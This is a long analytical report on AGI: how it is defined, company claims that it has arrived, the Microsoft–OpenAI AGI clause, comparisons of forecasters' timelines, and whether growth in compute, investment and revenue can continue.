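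Other critics reject the fourth step. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. Like Chollet, he is asking for efficient learning, which doesn't bear on what a model can do once trained. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, complained that Astra did nothing he couldn't do and was merely faster, which is an odd objection to calling it human-level. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark, though he said so two months before Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Torres describes.

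Most researchers disagreed with Chen and colleagues in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates most of the progress with agents, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

Company leaders have used other standards to claim that AGI has been achieved. On a podcast earlier in 2026, Lex Fridman defined AGI as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to *The Bridge to AGI*, he then remarked that a lot of people use such a thing for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away", a description that doesn't fit a lasting business. In September, Huang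 wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that AI may have reached a kind of AGI because Claude programs about as well as the company's best engineers. Most forecasters have in mind a much wider range of work than programming.

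### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between humans and machines after programs mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Chen and colleagues regard revising a sceptical hypothesis each time AI succeeds as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

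Some of the retreat was reasonable. Many people once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well, and chess programs proved them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that developers can build systems that pass the Turing test without the humanlike understanding people hoped it would detect. Sceptics should replace a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a sceptic who has replaced five in a row and is as confident as ever that AI will fail the sixth is ignoring the evidence.

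Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a recent case. Aguilera Briones cites the top score of 24% in a 2025 competition on the second version of the test as evidence against general intelligence. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that version, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anyone who relied on the low score should also give some weight to the high one.

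Companies face the opposite accusation, that they loosen the definition until their own products meet it. When Astra came out, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That is much harder to test than the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI launched Astra with benchmark results and demonstrations of it formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and filling in a draft tax return. None of these measures what share of valuable work Astra can do.

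Brockman was only giving his personal opinion, and he left users to decide for themselves. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). That answer makes it hard to accuse him of misapplying the charter, but it also makes his claim impossible to check.

### Marketing and the Microsoft contract

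Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the people trying to build it. They think the promise of AGI helps technology companies attract billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have strong incentives to declare that they have achieved AGI, since part of their market value may depend on having promised it.

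These incentives are a reason to distrust announcements, but they don't make the word meaningless. Shops use the word "organic" to sell vegetables, and inspectors can check the claim against a written standard. Companies are also spending enormous sums on a goal they call AGI, and people who want to discuss or oppose that goal need a name for it. Amodei's term "powerful AI" would also need a defined threshold.

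For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces how the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI changed.

| Date | Role of AGI in the agreement |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI plans to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end with AGI |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion (reported in December 2024) |
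| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates replace AGI as the limit on payments and rights |

The 2023 test is less precise than it looks. It required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would still have had to judge a prediction of future profits. It also measured money instead of cognition, so a very profitable advertising system might have passed.

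The panel's verdict would have had large consequences. According to OpenAI (2025), the October agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. But OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or $2 billion of every $10 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). An early verdict would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

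The clause no longer applies. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, but his statement had no effect under the contract.

OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to define AGI well and the legal resources to do it. They tied their contract first to a profit figure, then to a panel's judgment, and finally to calendar dates. That suggests the term is a poor basis for a contract. It is weaker evidence that nobody could define AGI, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

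### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones scores definitions on five criteria to judge whether they could settle a public dispute over AGI. A definition should provide a test that competent people could agree on, require breadth across different fields, say whether the AI must act autonomously, specify whom or what to compare the AI with, and keep the same meaning over time.

| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
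|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at various tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

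The charter's definition gets only a partial mark on every criterion. Researchers could in principle measure whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but this would be an enormous task and might require deploying the AI. Whoever applies the definition also chooses which occupations to count. The definition names human workers as the comparison, but it doesn't specify the quality, cost or supervision of the work, or how to update the list of occupations. The partial mark for autonomy seems harsh, since the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, though it doesn't specify how autonomous they must be.

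The charter's worst problem may be that its standard shifts as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when AI takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people move to other work. The automated task then makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, so AI could keep improving without ever doing "most" of it. The LEAP question is probably more stable because it compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025.

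The framework also includes questions about who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote the charter, sells the systems in question, and has not disclosed who inside the company may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat this as proof that the definition is wrong, and he keeps these answers separate from the scores so that a well-designed test doesn't obscure a conflict of interest.

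He designed the criteria for public verdicts, such as those that trigger a law or a contract, and accepts that forecasters may need different ones. A definition tied to a measurable trend could be very useful for predicting dates even if no regulator would adopt it.

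## Who expects AGI by 2028, and who expects it later?

Only a few forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. The heads of the leading AI companies mostly predict it will arrive between 2027 and 2029, while the median forecasts from large expert panels are in the 2040s or later.

Company leaders tend to say how many years away AGI is, so the dates here are calculated from when they made their forecasts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that "powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, or between late 2028 and late 2029 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

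OpenAI has published goals for automating AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI. In October 2025 Altman said the company was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI now says its best internal model can do an intern's work. The March 2028 goal is not a date for AGI, because an automated AI researcher might still be bad at other work, such as law or sales.

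Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for his long timelines, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports how likely each man thought it was that an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI) would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | What they forecast | Probability or date | Conditions |
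|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (reported) | – |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Scaling laws keep holding |
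| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 | – |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | – |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | – |
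| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
| Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | About 40% by around 2029, 70% before 2036 | No major pause |
| Prediction markets and Metaculus | Early 2026 | Various definitions of AGI | Central estimates in the 2030s | – |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
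| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 | – |

Legg's 65% is compatible with a much lower probability for TED-AI, which is a far harder standard than Minimal AGI.

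The LEAP medians look earlier than they really are. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for a date on the assumption that this would happen, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' overall median is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

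Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has several AGI questions with different criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that require robotics. Those questions cover more than cognitive work, so they are not directly comparable with TED-AI.

### Kokotajlo's forecast moved out and came back

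Kokotajlo has published AGI forecasts for longer than almost anyone else in this debate. The AI Futures Project has collected his median forecasts up to January 2026, using a definition close to TED-AI where possible. The two oldest are rough conversions from probabilities he gave at the time.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
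| November 2020 | About 2030 | – |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; slower gains from pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Coding agents improved faster than he expected |
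| November 2026 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April date comes from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. The last entry is based on Patel's statement that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, since TED-AI would have to arrive by then too. Kokotajlo's median therefore moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 over a year, then back to 2027 over ten months.

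His date for an Automated Coder has also moved closer, from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030.

New measurements caused only part of the April shift. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, or a third of the total shift.

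The November shift surprised the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues say that three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think METR's report implies. They are still working out why the model was wrong. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is twofold, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

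### Where the date 2034 came from

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, and some readers came away thinking AGI was now due in 2034. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave dates of the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and about 2034 for superintelligence.

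So 2034 was a date for superintelligence, which is far beyond AGI. Kokotajlo's median for AGI that month was December 2030.

The date probably wasn't Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence either. The forecasters' website opened with a prediction based on Lifland's settings, and the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and others presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The prediction also came from running the model once with every setting at its median, which can give a different answer from the median of many runs. The group has since changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings.

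### How other forecasts have moved

Other forecasters have changed direction at about the same times as Kokotajlo. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts using similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu, who has argued alongside Erdil for longer timelines, did not. During 2025, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

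FutureSearch argues that a forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. Years of revisions in mostly one direction therefore suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly to the evidence, although the reversal in 2025 shows that the direction is not guaranteed.

Hassabis's dates have changed less than his recent statements suggest. In January 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In June 2026 he was still saying three to five years, give or take a year, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That range then ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031. The midpoint of his latest range, two to three years, is spring 2029, only a few months later than the midpoint in January 2025. Kanchwala notes that other outlets quote longer ranges from early 2026, so it is uncertain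 exactly how his forecast changed.

Amodei has moved his date back slightly. In January 2025 he predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything by January 2028, according to Kanchwala. His June 2026 statement allows until about mid-2028. Anthropic had also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance.

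Survey forecasts have also moved earlier, in larger steps. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes this as a sign that ChatGPT surprised the researchers as much as everyone else.

The LEAP panel has come to expect somewhat larger effects from AI. It rates how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages are now close to electricity's 8, even though the panel doesn't expect AGI until the 2050s.

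### Why the groups disagree

People inside AI companies can use models that nobody else has seen. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore give some weight to company researchers who expect AI to automate their work soon. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Outsiders get this information late. The LEAP panel, for example, answered in April and May 2026, about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. But insiders can be wrong about what they see. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times faster at coding, and Lifland and colleagues think this was probably an overestimate.

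People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join an AI company or study AGI for a living. Lifland allowed for this in 2021 by assuming that people in AI and AI safety leaned towards short timelines, and he kept his own median at about 2060. He has since moved his median decades earlier, so the allowance now looks too large. This selection can make a group's average forecast too early even when its members know more than anyone else, and it is hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from knowledge.

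The specialists also influence one another. Lifland's work helped move Kokotajlo's median in February 2025, and Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast used a slower growth rate for coding speed-ups partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Forecasts of early AGI from these three people are therefore weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

Financial interest is a popular explanation for short timelines, but it can't explain the whole pattern of forecasts. Companies that need to raise billions do benefit when people believe AGI is close, and they risk little by being vague. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang gave a definition or a test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. However, the AI Futures Project sells no AI and wants a pause, yet its dates are earlier than Hassabis's.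 Amodei has called for slower development of AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect AGI later, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and would presumably benefit if investors expected automation soon.

Some forecasters start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956 without success. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, 70 failures in 70 years imply a 1 in 72 chance of success next year, or 1.4%. The chance of success within two years is 2.7%, and the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the 2090s. Nobody in the table relies on this rule alone, but it shows why a forecaster who starts from history needs a lot of evidence to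 reach 50% by 2028.

The rule's weakness is that it treats every year alike. A year in the 1970s, with a few hundred researchers and little computing power, counts as much as 2026. If progress depends on computing power and the number of researchers, a recent year amounts to far more attempts than an early one, so it has a higher chance of success. This is one reason people who follow the inputs to AI research tend to expect AGI sooner than skilled general forecasters do.

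### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

A 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies a median around the start of that year. LEAP's experts give a median of 2050, but their question is harder to satisfy because the AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be accepted as AGI by most of the panel.

Generous assumptions put an upper limit on what these requirements could explain.

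- **Cost.** Suppose the first TED-AI cost 1,000 times as much as the people it could replace. This is deliberately extreme, since the definition of TED-AI already limits computing power. The cost would have to fall 200-fold. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, so this would take about 4.6 years.
- **Release.** Suppose the developer then waited a year to sell it.
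- **Agreement.** Suppose the panel took another three years to accept that it was AGI.

These delays total 8.6 years, or about 40% of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because the delays could overlap and an AI as good as top experts could help cut its own costs. TED-AI is also the harder standard in one respect, because it requires performance at the level of top experts rather than LEAP's 90th percentile of professionals.

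Timing explains a little more of the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. In April 2026, when LEAP began its survey, the AI Futures Project's medians for TED-AI were about mid-2029 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2033 (Lifland), 17 to 21 years earlier than LEAP's. Some LEAP panellists might also have moved their forecasts earlier after the events of the autumn.

The forecasts also treat slowdowns differently. LEAP's panellists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might delay AI, while the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a long pause beginning soon would lower the AI Futures Project's 35–65% to about 25–46%.

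Most of the gap must therefore come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. In their debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question in the same month, yet Erdil gave 20% and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with the same training, employer and data often disagree widely about timelines.

Comparing medians makes this disagreement look larger than it is. Moving LEAP's dates 8.6 years earlier, to allow generously for the definition, turns its 20% chance by 2039 into a 20% chance by about 2030. The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% by the end of 2027. The disagreement is still serious, but both groups see a substantial chance of AGI within a few years of 2028. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo similarly did not consider the difference between their own probabilities huge, and agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

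### What each kind of forecast is good for

Company leaders' forecasts are most useful when they cover the near future and their own plans, because they know what their unreleased models can do and how much computing power they have ordered. Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it is reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Their statements about AGI are harder to use. In January 2025 Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 he said that "we are, like, in the singularity now", but neither remark gives a date that anyone could check.

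Specialist forecasters are the best source of reasons for expecting AGI by a given date. They define their milestones, publish ranges and explain each revision, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. The AI Futures Project's website lets visitors enter their own assumptions and get a new date. Specialist forecasters' median dates deserve less trust than their arguments, since Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years in 2026 alone.

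Surveys show how widely opinion varies beyond the few people who forecast AGI for a living, but they don't keep up with rapid change. The latest large survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems had begun to work. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift them by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

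LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying a fixed panel every month. It also includes superforecasters, who earned the title by predicting mostly geopolitical events unusually well. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them were in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is good evidence of general judgement, but it doesn't show that they can predict a technology with few precedents.

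Forecasts on prediction platforms change within hours of news, and the platforms score their users' accuracy. This makes them useful for questions that will resolve soon, such as a benchmark result by the end of the year. But no question with a demanding definition of AGI has resolved, so nobody knows whether users who do well on short-term questions are better than other users at predicting AGI.

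## Can computing power and investment keep growing fast enough?

Many short timelines assume that companies will keep training AI with more and more computing power, or *compute*, until at least 2028, and that researchers will keep finding ways to use it better. These inputs are easier to measure than intelligence.

### Twelvefold growth a year

80,000 Hours estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. The compute needed for a given level of performance also falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. For example, the final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the final run of a somewhat better model.

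Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in *effective compute*, about twelvefold a year. Over five years that comes to 12⁵, or about 250,000-fold, with about 1,000-fold from more compute and 240-fold from better algorithms. This is close to the 300,000-fold gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. If both trends hold, by around 2028 a company could train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in effective compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

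The fourfold figure is slightly low. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, reports that the computing power used for training has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on training has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, which together give 5.2-fold growth. But this is a long-run average, and little information is available about the largest models since early 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

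The threefold rate for algorithms is much less certain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also use a threefold rate. They multiply it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher investment, then round the result down to tenfold growth a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates of about 3 or 4. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate for reductions in the compute needed to match earlier models.

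With compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would increase about 33,000-fold in five years if algorithms improved twofold a year, and 100-million-fold if they improved tenfold. This difference affects forecast dates less than it seems to, because faster algorithmic progress would also mean that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took a larger increase in effective compute.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on how fast compute grows. One experiment compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. In a small training run, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. With 30 times as much compute, its advantage grew to 26-fold. If many innovations work like this, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more compute, and it will slow when compute growth slows. But the experiment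 used far less compute than modern training does, so Epoch AI treats the result as only suggestive.

None of this gives a date for AGI. Scaling laws predict how accurately a model will guess missing text, not how much useful work it can do. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, or whether compute is the main thing missing.

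### What could slow the growth

A lack of money is unlikely to prevent the next increase in training compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that a training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost about $6 billion, on a cluster of chips worth about $60 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford that, but a further hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars.

Leading companies have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% in five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply.

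Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and chips' computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030 to keep the supply of computing power growing fourfold a year. That is more than a sixth of today's world economy, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could pay for it.

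Electricity is a smaller part of the cost, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it, but building power plants quickly enough is difficult. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion by 2030 would take that to 40%. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already be building or planning most of the sites they will use in 2028. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025) forecasts that construction times will become a growing constraint.

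Text for pretraining is also limited, which *Slowdown After 2028* gives as one reason to expect slower progress. Developers can partly offset the shortage by training models on earlier models' correct solutions to verifiable tasks, but this may help least with the office work that AI does badly.

Finally, each discovery tends to be harder than the last, so steady progress in algorithms needs more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, and its competitors want the same people. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until 2030 and more slowly after that, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

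### Could compute growth fall to 50% a year?

Chip manufacturing is probably the firmest limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips. Their output could grow quickly at first because TSMC could shift advanced capacity from mobile phones, which had been using most of it. AI chips now take about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes the kind required.

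80,000 Hours suggests that, even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). The table shows how long effective compute would then take to grow as much as it now does in two years. The slower rates for algorithms are hypothetical.

| Scenario | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time needed |
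|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4× a year | 3× a year | 12× a year | 2 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.56× | 3× | 4.7× | 3.2 years |
| Algorithms slow somewhat | 1.56× | 2× | 3.1× | 4.4 years |
| Algorithms slow a lot | 1.56× | 1.5× | 2.3× | 5.8 years |

The estimate of 50% annual growth in compute is probably somewhat low. The 20% for chip production is based partly on a semiconductor analyst's interview remarks, and chipmakers could respond to higher demand. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 alone, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, while 80,000 Hours gives a figure of $150 billion for five years. The 30% for better chips leaves out the gains from adapting them to AI, which 80,000 Hours elsewhere puts at another 30% a year. Including those gains would let compute double every year, though chip designers can't keep finding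 them indefinitely.

The slowdown would also be gradual, because existing chips keep working. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and 1.56-fold a year after that, and nobody retires old chips, total installed computing power still grows by 94% in the first year of slower sales growth, 75% in the second and 67% in the third.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). They examined power, chips, data and latency (delays within the training process), and concluded that a training run with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would probably be feasible by 2030. If compute instead reached 1,000 times GPT-4's in 2028 and then grew by 56% a year, it would be only about 2,400 times GPT-4's by 2030.

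### Why the yearly chance might fall after 2030

If AGI depends on effective compute, it is most likely to arrive while effective compute is growing fastest. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 20% chance of producing AGI (an invented figure). If effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, the chance of AGI that year is 21%. The chance falls to 14% with 4.7-fold growth and to 8% with 2.3-fold growth.

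This is why Todd and some other forecasters put so much of their probability before about 2030. His own rough figures imply a smaller drop than the one in this example. If his 40% covers the period to the end of 2029 and his 70% the period to the end of 2035, the yearly chance of transformative AI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, falls from about 15% to 11%. So even on this argument, failure to reach AGI by 2030 would not mean it was decades away.

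New methods weaken the argument, because they have often brought large gains without a surge in compute. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on compute for the reinforcement learning that produced R1, a reasoning model that matched many of o1's results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the gains may be smaller in other areas.

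A new idea could therefore produce AGI in the 2030s even if compute were growing slowly. However, new methods tend to need little compute only at first. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so its compute use can now grow only about as fast as the total. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so a shortage would probably delay the next method as well. 80,000 Hours expects useful new methods every year or two, but advances as fundamental as deep learning only about once a decade. Someone who thinks AGI requires an advance that fundamental has little reason to expect it before 2030 in particular.

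### What revenue can show

Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue is the hardest measure of AI progress to game, because companies pay for AI only if they find it useful. Revenue also helps pay for the next generation of chips.

80,000 Hours put the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $100 billion in autumn 2026. This revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold rate in the first nine months of 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, in the sense that it could do most remote work. That sum is just under a tenth of world output, of which white-collar wages make up about a quarter.

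| Starting revenue | Growth a year | Time to reach $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, September 2026 | 3× | 4.2 years | December 2030 |
| $100 billion, September 2026 | 5.5× | 2.7 years | June 2029 |
| $131 billion, November 2026 | 2.4× | 4.9 years | Autumn 2031 |

All three dates are later than 2028. Even at 5.5-fold growth, revenue would be only about $4.6 trillion at the end of that year. But businesses take time to adopt new technology, so AI might be able to do most remote work well before revenue reached $10 trillion.

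The last row reflects a slowdown in autumn 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

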